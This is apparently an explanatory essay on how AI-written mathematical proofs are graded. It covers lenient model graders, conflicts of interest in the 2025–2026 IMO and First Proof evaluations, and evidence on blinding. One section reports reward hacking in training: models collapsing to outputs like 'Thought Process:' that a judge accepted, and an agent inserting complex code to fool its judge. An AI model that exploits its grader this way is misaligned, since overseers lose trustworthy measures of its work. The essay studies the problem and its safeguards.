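Two more expensive models marked 200 of the solutions. People had passed 57 of these, while the published agreement rates imply that Claude Opus 4.7 passed 78 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, passed 77. Both models would have overstated the share of correct solutions by about ten percentage points. Opus cost a hundred times as much per proof as GPT-OSS-120B, but its verdicts were not measurably better.

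Rounding explains some of this, since a grader that couldn't give a 4 or a 5 may have given a 6. It also affects DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which counted almost exactly the right share of problems as solved even though its marks averaged 0.79 points too low on 400 of the solutions.

The same graders behaved differently on the 435 proofs in ProofBench, of which experts passed 21.6%. Gemma passed 24.8%, so most of its leniency disappeared, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 16.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also harsh in Trojan-Bench, where most graders with a rubric were generous.

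No published test appears to cover graders released since mid-2026. Greater mathematical ability should help them find errors, but they may still be lenient, because some graders in QEDBENCH described a flaw and passed the proof anyway.

Training can make a grader less lenient. Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the synthetic proofs from Trojan-Bench. On proofs of this kind, its mean error with a rubric fell from +3.23 points out of seven to +0.27. But its weighted kappa rose only from 0.02 to 0.35, so it still agreed poorly with the intended marks on individual proofs.

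### Training against a flawed grader

In a test, a grader's errors distort the score of a finished model. In training they can change the model, because the mark is a reward. The model writes several proofs of the same problem, the grader marks them, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to write proofs like those with the highest marks. A common procedure, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. In its standard form:

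**push towards an attempt = (its mark − average mark for the group) / spread of the group's marks**

When training compares attempts with each other, a grader that adds one point to every proof does no harm, because the extra point cancels. Errors that favour one attempt over another do cause harm. If a polished but wrong proof and a correct proof both get 7, training reinforces them equally. If the correct proof is terse and gets only 5, training favours the wrong one. Over many rounds, the model can get better at producing whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

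*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a simple task in which a model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker tests only the last pair. An answer with five wrong pairs can therefore get the same reward as a correct one, so the reward gives the model no incentive to get the first five right. A proof grader that checked only the conclusion would likewise give a model no incentive to get the earlier steps right.

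Researchers have measured how training with faulty checkers harms models on tasks other than written proofs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such training, describes a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python". Training against it cut the share of questions the model answered correctly on the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a checker that wrongly rewarded answers opening with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. When a flaw gave a false pass only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because the advantage was too small.

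Language models used as judges have failed in similar ways. In one case in the survey, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", an opening that its judge accepted. In another, which used competition problems with short answers, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly passed answers were empty. *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports a subtler exploit, in which an agent in training learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions and this led the judge to pass them wrongly. Adding a style check stopped the exploit.

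No published case of such a collapse appears to involve full written proofs. A proof grader with a detailed rubric is probably harder to fool with a single word. The more realistic danger is that the model gradually learns to write proofs whose gaps are harder to see, and an average reward that rises throughout training would not reveal this.

Qu and colleagues tried to make their reward strict. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric that listed points for progress, claims that earn nothing, and deductions for particular faults. The model's scores on IMO-ProofBench and ProofBench rose as the training reward rose, and the researchers had kept the problems in both test sets out of the training set. This suggests the model improved at mathematics, provided the graders of those test sets did not share GPT-OSS-20B's weaknesses.

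In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained both a proof writer and a grader. Experts first marked a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader earned more reward the closer its mark was to theirs. But the grader could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right mark and inventing faults to justify it, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real. That model's own scores for the quality of the grader's analyses rose from an average of 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grader's marks.

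They also found that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader could easily find flaws. To discourage this, they based 24% of the model's reward on the accuracy of its self-assessment and 76% on the grader's mark for the proof. If the grader gives a proof 0, the model earns 0.24 for also giving it 0 and describing its faults accurately, but nothing for giving it 1. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

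As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and a fixed grader would have missed more of them. Shao and colleagues therefore had the grader analyse each new proof many times. They gave the proof the lowest mark from any analysis, provided that the second model confirmed the faults described in enough of the analyses giving that mark. A proof counted as correct only if no analysis found a genuine fault. They then trained the next version of the grader on these labels.

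Mathematical experts marked the final contest proofs and judged that the model had fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam. The model could not have earned those marks just by exploiting its grader, unless the experts missed the same errors.

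## What happens when a developer arranges the grading of its own model?

The expert marks for DeepSeekMath-V2 come from a paper by the team that built it. Developers often report marks for their own models, partly because outsiders have no access to a model before its release. This creates a conflict of interest, a tie such as employment, payment or funding that gives a grader or organiser a stake in the result. A developer who arranges the grading can choose the graders, the standard they apply, the outputs they see and whether to publish the score. Each choice can inflate a score even if nobody is dishonest.

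### How honest choices inflate a score

A developer looking for graders will naturally turn to people it knows, who may want the system to succeed and so give a questionable step the benefit of the doubt. The number of graders also matters if it depends on the first grader's verdict. Suppose a proof is wrong and each expert independently has a 30% chance of accepting it. When the developer consults three experts, the majority decides.

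| How the developer consults experts | Chance that the wrong proof passes |
|---|---|
| Asks three from the start | 22% |
| Asks one, and asks two more only if the first rejects the proof | 36% |
| Asks one, and asks two more only if the first accepts the proof | 15% |

A developer that believes in its system will probably be more surprised by a rejection than by an acceptance, and so more likely to seek further opinions after a rejection. That habit raises the chance of a false pass from 22% to 36%, even if no expert is biased.

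The choice of rubric also matters. In the earlier hundred-proof example, the same system scored 50% under one defensible rubric and 30% under another. A developer who reads the proofs before choosing between the two already knows which would give its system the higher score, and may find the arguments for that one more convincing.

Choosing which output to submit can have a larger effect. Suppose a system solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the person choosing always recognises a correct proof. The submitted proof will then be correct 64% of the time with two attempts and 87% of the time with four. The grader makes no error in passing these proofs, but the score now measures the system together with an expert who sorts its work. If the person choosing makes mistakes, extra attempts also make it more likely that a wrong proof is accepted. A grader who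 passes 20% of wrong proofs has a 59% chance of passing at least one of four wrong proofs.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes an analogy from the mathematician Terence Tao. Six students on an olympiad team give their solutions to the team leader, who submits only the best one for each question. The students write every word, but a team that might not reliably earn bronze under the normal rules could reliably earn gold this way. In another version, the leader silently withdraws the team if no student has a satisfactory solution.

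Developers who withdraw silently distort the public record even when every published score is accurate. Suppose five developers each have an independent 30% chance of a gold-medal score, and only the successful ones announce their results. The public then has an 83% chance of hearing about at least one gold but will never hear about a failure. Students can't withdraw this way. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that the contest publishes the marks even of contestants who score zero on a problem.

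### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems. Both models got full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and nothing on Problem 6. The companies had arranged the grading differently.

OpenAI recruited its own graders. Its researcher Alexander Wei said that three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and that the scores became final only after "unanimous consensus" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, reports that the grading was blind but does not explain what OpenAI kept from the graders.

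Unanimity is a strict requirement if one dissenter can block a pass, but it is less informative if graders reach it by discussion, since a panel that began with marks of 7, 7 and 6 could then agree on 7. Wei's announcement gives only the final marks, so it doesn't show how often the three medallists disagreed at first.

DeepMind's marks came from IMO coordinators, who also decide the student contestants' marks. In their announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) say the coordinators used the same criteria as for students. The announcement also quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score of 35.

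According to a note at the end, the IMO's review covered the submitted answers but not DeepMind's system, processes or underlying model. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that Dolinar said the IMO could not validate how much computing was used, whether a human had been involved, or whether the results could be reproduced. So DeepMind handed over the choice of graders and grading standard, but outsiders still had to trust its account of how it had produced and selected the proofs.

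Some of the contest's graders objected even to the word "official". According to the coordinator's post, coordinators mark a student's work using a confidential scheme and hear from the student's team leader. They also consult other coordinators and the problem's captain so that similar scripts get similar marks. At the closing party, by contrast, representatives of AI companies walked around with laptops and asked coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. In *IMO 2025* (2025), another grader calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting one or two coordinators is very different from going through channels that all the officials endorse.

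Neither post names the company. Dolinar's statement shows that DeepMind had more than an informal opinion from a coordinator at a party, but not whether the coordinators discussed DeepMind's proofs as thoroughly as they would a student's.

The *IMO 2025* post also suggests why the checking was hurried. One company announced its result within an hour after the students received their medals, and employees of another then approached graders during a celebratory dinner. Edwards identifies the first company as OpenAI and reports that DeepMind then brought its announcement forward. The IMO had asked companies to wait until 28 July, although OpenAI's Noam Brown said the organiser he spoke to had asked for a delay only until after the closing ceremony. The dispute was mostly about courtesy to the students, but racing to publish also leaves less time for careful marking.

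The full procedure matters more for some proofs than for others. A commenter on the coordinator's post observes that a clean proof along expected lines is quick and easy to grade, whereas a messy one requires a consistent ruling on how many points to deduct for each gap. OpenAI's proofs were messier than DeepMind's. Ernest Davis, a former olympiad contestant quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, compared OpenAI's proofs to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances, and called DeepMind's style smooth and elegant. OpenAI's own panel therefore graded the proofs for which the contest's rulings on gaps mattered most.

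### The objections and OpenAI's reply

*OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Thang Luong, who led the technical work on DeepMind's entry, argued that outsiders could not verify OpenAI's gold-medal claim because OpenAI had not used the IMO's official guidelines. Luong had a conflict of interest too, as an employee of OpenAI's direct competitor. But the objection doesn't depend on trusting Luong, because the IMO's marking schemes are confidential and OpenAI's panel had no official access to them. Three experienced medallists could probably predict most of a scheme, but perhaps not how it treats a particular omission.

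Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was also sceptical. Scientific American cites him in arguing that olympiad questions are unlike the problems of professional mathematicians, which can take years to solve. This objection would apply even if the grading were perfect.

Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the developer had not disclosed before the contest. He said this was not aimed at any particular company. His position would apply to the methods behind both scores of 35, since, according to the coordinator's post, no formal agreement or rules governed AI participation that year.

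OpenAI replied that it had not turned down official grading of this kind. Brown said the IMO had written to OpenAI about two months earlier to offer a contest in the formal language Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and nobody had offered it a contest in ordinary language. An unnamed person involved in the official process, quoted by OpenAI's critic Mikhail Samin, expected that the company could have taken part if it had asked.

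OpenAI's better reply was to publish its proofs straight away. Edwards reports that it planned to release its grading rubrics as well. A reader who distrusts the panel can mark the proofs again, and competitors have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. One commenter on the coordinator's post read both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and informally judged that they would most likely all get 7, though the commenter said OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 spent a long time "talking its way around in circles". Luong and the two IMO graders objected to the procedure, but their reported comments don't identify an error in OpenAI's proofs.

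Publishing the proofs doesn't reveal how many attempts the developer discarded. Wei said that on Problem 6 the model "knew" it had no correct solution, so OpenAI had no proof to submit.

### One point away from silver

The minimum score for a gold medal in 2025 was 35, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). A model with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth scored exactly 35, so losing one point for a small omission in any of the five proofs would have reduced the result to a silver.

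Suppose that official coordinators would have had a 10% chance of taking a point off each proof, independently of the others. The chance of keeping all five points is:

**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59**

So the model would have a 59% chance of gold, even though its expected total is only half a point below 35. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of losing a point.

| Chance of losing a point on each proof | Expected total | Chance of gold |
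|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.95 | 95% |
| 5% | 34.75 | 77% |
| 10% | 34.5 | 59% |
| 20% | 34 | 33% |

These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones for OpenAI's proofs. Independence between the proofs is also doubtful, because all five had the same unusual style. Coordinators might have taken a point off every proof if they objected to that style, and taken no points off if they didn't. The chance of gold in the third row of the table would then be 90%. If they never took a point off more than one proof, it would be 50%.

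Slightly lenient grading therefore affects the total much less than the medal. An unofficial panel that was slightly too lenient would still have been right that the model could solve about five of the six problems, a remarkable result in 2025. DeepMind's medal was just as close to the cutoff, but official graders had already decided whether its proofs would lose a point.

### Perfect scores in 2026

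A year later, several models reportedly scored at or near the maximum. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, a story from the news agency AFP, reports that two Chinese companies announced scores of 100%, Huawei for its system Celia and Xiaohongshu for dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 student contestants had full marks.

After the students had sat the exam, companies received the problems and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention during testing and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. If so, companies had less freedom than in 2025, because the ban also stopped staff from choosing between outputs by hand. A system could still generate many proofs and choose one automatically, but that choice would be part of the system's performance.

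Official graders gave at least one entry, the system built on the Nemotron models, less credit for its two incorrect proofs than model-based evaluations had. They gave it 30 points in total, one above the gold cutoff of 29.

Other people tested models on the same problems without the IMO's involvement. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that four models had each scored 42 out of 42, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by a company that makes a coding tool, gave Kimi K3 35. The two tests may have used different prompts, and the model's answers vary from run to run, so the seven-point difference could come from the proofs, the marking or both.

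Cline's test combined careful grading with generous selection of scores. Two automated graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, marked every proof against a rubric without being told which model had written it, and a third model settled their disagreements. But Cline ran each model several times and kept each model's best score on each problem, after fixing faults in its own software that had lowered some models' scores.

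The headline result was DeepSeek V4 Flash's score of 30. Its marks were 7, 4, 3, 7, 7 and 2, so nine of its points were partial credit for unfinished or faulty proofs. Automated graders have often been too generous with partial credit, and with two fewer points the model would have missed gold. The 12 cents in the title is the price of the model's best run and excludes its other attempts. Cline discloses all this in its post, and adds that small changes can shift the scores, but not in the title.

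A perfect score also leaves no room for a deduction. If each of six correct proofs has a 10% chance of losing a point, the chance of scoring 42 is 53%. Unlike in 2025, a model that loses one point still wins gold comfortably, with 41.

### How Google DeepMind graded Aletheia

Olympiad organisers can offer official marks, but First Proof had no plan to provide any when it released its first ten research problems on 5 February 2026. Abouzaid and colleagues, who run the project, describe that batch as an informal experiment in which they neither enforced rules nor graded solutions. They introduced both for the second batch, but a developer that wanted a score on the first had to make all four choices itself.

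In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain how Google DeepMind produced the solutions. Tony Feng led the project with Thang Luong, who had objected to OpenAI's olympiad grading. Aletheia, which is based on Gemini, ran in two versions with different underlying models. Both returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing usable for the other four. The team reported the better solution to each of the six and says its own expertise helped it choose.

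| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question | Correct |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, by majority | Correct, by majority |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| **Solved** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

The headline result of six out of ten therefore describes the two versions together. Selection has an even larger effect on the system's apparent reliability. Experts rejected three of the twelve solutions, but a majority accepted all six preferred ones. This matters because Feng and colleagues present reliability as a main aim of Aletheia, which is designed to return nothing when it can't find a solution.

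Before experts saw the solutions, another Gemini model checked them, prompted to act as a peer reviewer for a leading journal. It discarded a solution to Problem 3 as wrong. Experts later rejected three others, two of which the model had rated correct. It had rated the third, Aletheia A's answer to Problem 7, fixable and rewritten it, but the new version still had a fatal flaw.

For the final verdicts, the team consulted at least two academic mathematicians on each problem, some of them partly affiliated with Google, and asked more people when confidence was lower. The paper's summary table and text differ on whether three or four experts assessed the solutions to Problems 2 and 5, but both describe the verdicts on the reported solutions as unanimous.

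DeepMind based the grading standard on its own reading of First Proof's guidance. Feng and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it was "publishable after minor revisions", within the normal range of peer review. This choice was not unusual, since First Proof itself later passed solutions that needed minor revisions. But the team relaxed First Proof's explicit requirement that citations include precise statement numbers. Many of Aletheia's solutions lacked these numbers, and the team accepted them because published papers often cite results just as loosely.

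### The split over Problem 8

The experts all agreed about the reported solutions to five of the problems but split over Problem 8, a question in symplectic geometry. Three outside specialists judged Aletheia B's solution correct before the deadline. A mathematician inside the company then raised doubts, and the team sought more opinions. It eventually had seven verdicts, from four specialists and three mathematicians in neighbouring fields. Five called the solution correct, while one specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field called it incomplete.

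The solution smooths a surface made of flat pieces, first near its corners and then along its edges. The dissenters thought the step from corners to edges needed a more detailed argument. None of the seven experts reported an error, but most, including some who passed the solution, found parts of it vague. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts agreed about the mathematics and differed over what counts as a minor revision.

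That is a plausible reading, and it makes Problem 8 a disagreement about the pass mark. The number of problems solved is six if a majority is enough and five if the verdict must be unanimous. The vote was also closer than it looks if the three specialists who had already approved the solution were among the seven and kept to their verdicts, because the four later opinions were then evenly split.

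Unusually for a developer grading its own work, an insider raised the first doubt about a solution that outsiders had unanimously passed, and the team then sought more critics. In the earlier table, seeking further opinions only after an acceptance gave the lowest chance of a false pass. One case is not enough to show that affiliated graders are generally strict. The internal mathematician may have read the proof more carefully, or may have worried about the embarrassment of a false claim, which is also a stake in the result.

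Other verdicts moved as well. At 11:07 p.m. Pacific time on 13 February, 52 minutes before First Proof was due to release its solutions, DeepMind emailed its solutions and provisional verdicts to the organisers. The team had by then assessed nine of the twelve solutions, and it later changed its mind about three of those:

- **Problem 7, Aletheia B.** The team had little expertise in the subject and guessed that the solution was incorrect. After a closer look it decided that the solution was correct.
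- **Problem 8, Aletheia A.** Three experts had passed the solution after quick appraisals. On closer examination they found gaps, and the team downgraded it to inadequate.
- **Problem 10, Aletheia A.** The team had listed it as incorrect because of a miscommunication with one expert. The experts then agreed that it was correct.

Two of the changes raised a verdict and one lowered it, so the team did not revise only in its own favour. The changes also show how unreliable a quick expert appraisal can be, even when three people agree. The email was a useful safeguard because it proved that the solutions predated the official ones and left a record that DeepMind could not quietly withdraw.

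*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which tests an automated proof checker, also treats Aletheia A's answer to Problem 7 as invalid and Aletheia B's as valid. This is only weak support for DeepMind's revised verdicts, because the paper may have started from them. Aletheia A's well-hidden error was to apply a rule about the Euler characteristic without checking that its space was finite in the sense the rule requires. First Proof's official commentary warns about this exact fallacy, but DeepMind's team had listed the answer as incorrect in the email it sent before the official solutions came out.

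### OpenAI's claims about the same problems

OpenAI tried the first batch with an unreleased internal model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced in mid-February 2026 that six solutions, to Problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. After First Proof's commentary appeared and other mathematicians examined the solution to Problem 2, the company accepted that this solution was probably wrong but stood by the other five.

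A developer's first verdict is provisional, as OpenAI's withdrawal of one of its six claims illustrates. However, OpenAI had presented the claims as likely rather than certain, and it made the correction possible by publishing the solutions.

OpenAI's five and DeepMind's six are not directly comparable. Pachocki said staff gave the model no mathematical ideas, but asked it to expand some proofs after feedback from experts, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. DeepMind's team never asked Aletheia to clarify or expand anything. Feng and colleagues discuss whether such a request would make a solution less autonomous. They think it might be acceptable if the developer publishes the whole exchange and the human supplies no mathematical content. But they point out that it takes an expert to know which step of a research proof to question. By asking the system to "explain this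 step", the expert directs it to the weakest part of its argument, which can improve the proof before the final grading.

### Does a stake in the result change the marks?

None of these cases isolates the effect of a conflict of interest on graders. OpenAI's medallists and the IMO's coordinators marked different proofs. Aletheia's reviewers included affiliated and independent mathematicians, but the paper doesn't list their verdicts by affiliation. A controlled study would give the same proofs, some with known errors, to graders whom the developer employs or pays and to graders with no such tie. Both groups would need equal expertise and would use the same rubric. The difference between their false pass rates would measure the effect of the conflict of interest.

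Medicine has far more evidence about sponsors and results, though it applies only indirectly to proofs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies with different funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on how well the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50% of other studies had favourable results, for example, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did.

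These ratios can't be used to estimate score inflation for AI proofs. Clinical trials measure patients, whereas proof graders judge an argument that others can reread. Some of the difference may also be real, because companies may sponsor trials of the treatments most likely to work. Similarly, an AI developer is more likely to enter a contest when it has a strong model.

In the review, the sponsored studies were no worse than the others on most standard measures of trial quality, and they reported satisfactory blinding more often, so poor blinding can't explain their better results. Sponsors can influence a result through choices that those measures largely miss, such as which treatment to use for comparison and which findings to publish. Cline's olympiad test had the same weakness. Its graders didn't know whose proofs they were marking, but the company kept only the best score on each problem.

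## Does hiding the author's identity make grading fairer?

Hiding the author's identity removes any bias that comes from knowing who wrote a proof, unless the writing reveals the author. Experiments suggest that this bias is strongest when an argument is doubtful, and small or absent when the argument is clearly sound. Blinded grading doesn't correct for a lenient rubric or the selection of a system's best outputs, and persuasive writing can still mislead a grader.

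### What an organiser can hide

| What the organiser hides | From whom | Bias this can remove | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system wrote the proof | Graders | Favouring a system for its reputation or its developer | Trusting or distrusting all machines |
| Whether a person or a machine wrote it | Graders | Trusting or distrusting machines | Favouring fluent writing, whoever produced it |
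| Who the graders are | Developers and the public | Leniency due to pressure, or to fear of offending a company | The graders' own loyalties |
| What other graders said | Graders | Copying an earlier verdict | Errors that all the graders make |

Blinding is often partial. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus knew that a model had written every proof but not which model, and First Proof also anonymised its submissions. Hiding the model's name protects comparisons between systems from favouritism, but a grader who distrusts machines could still mark every proof down.

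Removing the author's name achieves little if only one system could have written the proofs. When a company hires experts to grade its own olympiad entry, they know whose work they are reading. To hide this from them, the company would have to mix in proofs by other systems or by people.

Hiding graders' verdicts from each other keeps the graders independent. If a wrong proof has a 30% chance of getting past each of two independent graders, it gets past both 9% of the time. If the second grader always follows the first, it gets past both 30% of the time. Graders can still discuss a disagreement once each has recorded a mark.

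### A famous name on a mathematical argument

The experiment closest to this subject predates AI proofs. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, asked research mathematicians to rate online how far an argument persuaded them, from 0 to 100. For each argument, chance decided whether a reader saw its source. There were four arguments:

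- **Heuristic.** Timothy Gowers argues that the digits of π behave like random digits, so a million sevens in a row should appear somewhere. He doesn't present this as a proof.
- **Picture.** J. E. Littlewood offers a diagram as the only proof needed of a theorem about applying an increasing function over and over.
- **Induction.** A textbook proves an upper bound for the nth prime number.
- **Inequality.** George Pólya proves, in a more complicated argument, an inequality between the area under a polynomial's graph and the area of a triangle.

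The table shows the average ratings without and with the name in three experiments, which involved 190, 71 and 214 mathematicians.

| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic (Gowers) | 35.8 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 40.0 | 24.2 → 35.8 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 36.1 → 53.4 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 36.2 → 47.6 |
| Induction (textbook) | 82.2 → 80.3 | not used | 90.4 → 83.9 |
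| Inequality (Pólya) | not used | 78.7 → 78.7 | not used |

Attributing the two informal arguments to Gowers and Littlewood raised their ratings by 10 to 24 points, and all six differences were statistically significant. Naming the source did not significantly change the ratings of either formal proof. In the third experiment, readers were told to use only the information in the argument, but the names still added more than 11 points. Hiding a name is therefore more reliable than asking graders to ignore it.

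Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that this pattern arises because a name matters only when the reader is still uncertain after reading the argument. The first experiment also included 194 undergraduates, and Littlewood's name did not raise their ratings of the picture. Many commented that a picture is not a proof, as their lecturers had taught them. If this explanation is right, a firm rule reduces the influence of a name by leaving readers less uncertain, and a precise rubric might do the same for graders of AI proofs.

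The evidence that names don't affect ratings of formal proofs is weak. Only 60 mathematicians rated Pólya's proof, so the experiment could have missed a true effect of about 15 points. The textbook was a less impressive source than the two famous mathematicians. Neither formal proof contained an error, so the ratings can't show whether a respected name helps a wrong proof pass. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos expect names to matter more for extremely difficult proofs and for readers who are short of time. Both conditions are common when experts grade research-level AI proofs.

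One participant reasoned that a reputable mathematician would have mentioned any evidence against the claim. This reasoning is sensible when deciding whether to believe a theorem, but it is circular in an evaluation, because the marks are supposed to measure how reliable the system is. If a system got extra credit for its past record, that credit would improve its record further.

Interviews show a similar effect with lesser-known authors. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021), nine mathematicians read three proofs with small omissions. The interviewers first said that a colleague had written the proofs, and later that a student had. Most accepted the proofs as a colleague's work but were more critical of the same text as a student's work.

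The interviewers always named the colleague first, so some of the change may have come from a second, closer reading. Treating a student and a colleague differently can also be correct, because a student has to demonstrate knowledge of a step that a lecturer may leave to the audience. A blinded grader can't tell which standard applies, and so needs a rule about omitted steps even more than Weber's interviewees did.

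### Labelling the same work as human or AI

Apparently, no one has published a study in which people mark the same mathematics under human and AI labels. A label could plausibly raise or lower a mark. A grader might dismiss a gap in a mathematician's proof as a routine omission but see the same gap in an AI proof as a sign that the model couldn't fill it.

The nearest evidence concerns everyday reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 adults rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories, using a scale from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw all the comments with the same label or with no label. The fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. The label made little difference to ratings of the sound comments.

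In this study, the human label made bad reasoning look better, but the AI label did not make good reasoning look worse. Participants who believed a person had written the comments, with or without AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner, perhaps because they checked less carefully. If mathematicians behave the same way, labels would do little harm in a test of only AI proofs, but would matter more in a comparison with human contestants, whose wrong proofs might get undeserved credit.

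That is a big assumption, because the participants were members of the public judging short comments. Still, the results resemble those of Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, since in both cases the source mattered for weak arguments but not for sound ones. The labels had little effect on three language models that rated the same comments. Hiding the human or AI label may therefore matter less for automated graders than for people, at least in this kind of task.

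Labels had a weaker effect in two other settings. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students rated a tutor's feedback about equally whether they believed the tutor was a person or an AI. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied the true source and the label separately. A human label raised the average trust score by 0.13, from 3.67 to 3.80. Text written by an AI scored about 0.23 higher than text written by people, whatever the label. Hiding the labels would have removed the smaller effect but not the larger one, which came from the text.

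### Blinding in medicine and peer review

Clinical trials provide the most direct measurements of what blinding does. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, combined 21 trials in which assessors who knew each patient's treatment and assessors who did not both judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The researchers excluded trials in which the assessors could see each other's results.

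They compared odds ratios, the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds without it. A lower ratio means a better treatment. On average, the ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the ratio from blinded ones (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found a ratio of 0.50, for example, unblinded assessors would typically find 0.32.

Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among patients who had the new treatment and 18% fewer among the others, so they were more lenient towards both groups but favoured the new treatment. In a typical trial, changing the verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the difference. A few favourable verdicts can therefore distort a comparison of treatments or AI systems, even when graders agree about most cases.

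The outcomes were mostly subjective, as are verdicts on whether a gap in a proof needs a minor or major revision. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, 2013) extended the comparison to outcomes on a scale, which are closer to marks out of seven. It covered 24 trials and again found substantial bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Clinical trials with nonblinded outcome assessors have high observer bias* (2013).

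Like the figures on industry sponsorship, the size of the bias in trials probably doesn't apply to proofs, which others can reread. The direction may also differ, because trial assessors usually hope a new treatment works, while some mathematicians would be pleased to see a machine fail.

Peer reviewers are the same sort of expert as proof graders. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment at a computer science conference. Four reviewers read each paper, and only two could see the authors' names and affiliations. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. If half of the blinded reviewers would review a paper positively, a multiplier of 2.10 raises that share to 68% among reviewers who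 can see who wrote it.

The result for companies is especially relevant, because well-known companies build many of the AI systems in these evaluations. But the reviewers were judging more than correctness, and they could ask for the papers they wanted to read. Those who saw the names asked for 22% fewer papers than those who didn't, and preferred papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have had different interests in the papers they reviewed.

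Tomkins and colleagues describe another experiment that avoids the problem of choice. An orthopaedics journal sent reviewers an invented study attributed to two past presidents of a surgeons' academy, but showed the names to only some of them. Among the 119 reviewers who responded, those who saw the names were more favourable. Every reviewer had the same text, so its quality can't explain the difference.

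Blinding may also make graders disagree more. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) summarises a study in which hiding authors' names reduced the advantage of prestigious authors less than the researchers had hoped, and reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied more. The blinded reviews weren't necessarily less accurate, since reviewers who see the same famous name may agree partly because they share a bias towards it. But the name may also be real evidence of quality, so hiding it would add noise. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, reviewers who saw the names favoured senior authors. Blinded and unblinded reviews agreed on only 40% of the top-rated papers, partly because both were noisy.

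Hiding authors' identities can also hide conflicts of interest. Tomkins and colleagues note that the American Economic Association dropped double-blind review in 2011, partly because it made authors' conflicts harder for reviewers to spot. Graders who don't know which company's proofs they are grading can't declare their own conflicts either, so the organiser has to check for them before handing out the proofs.

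### Recognising the author from the writing

Removing the name is not enough if a grader can recognise the author's style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models do this from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones.

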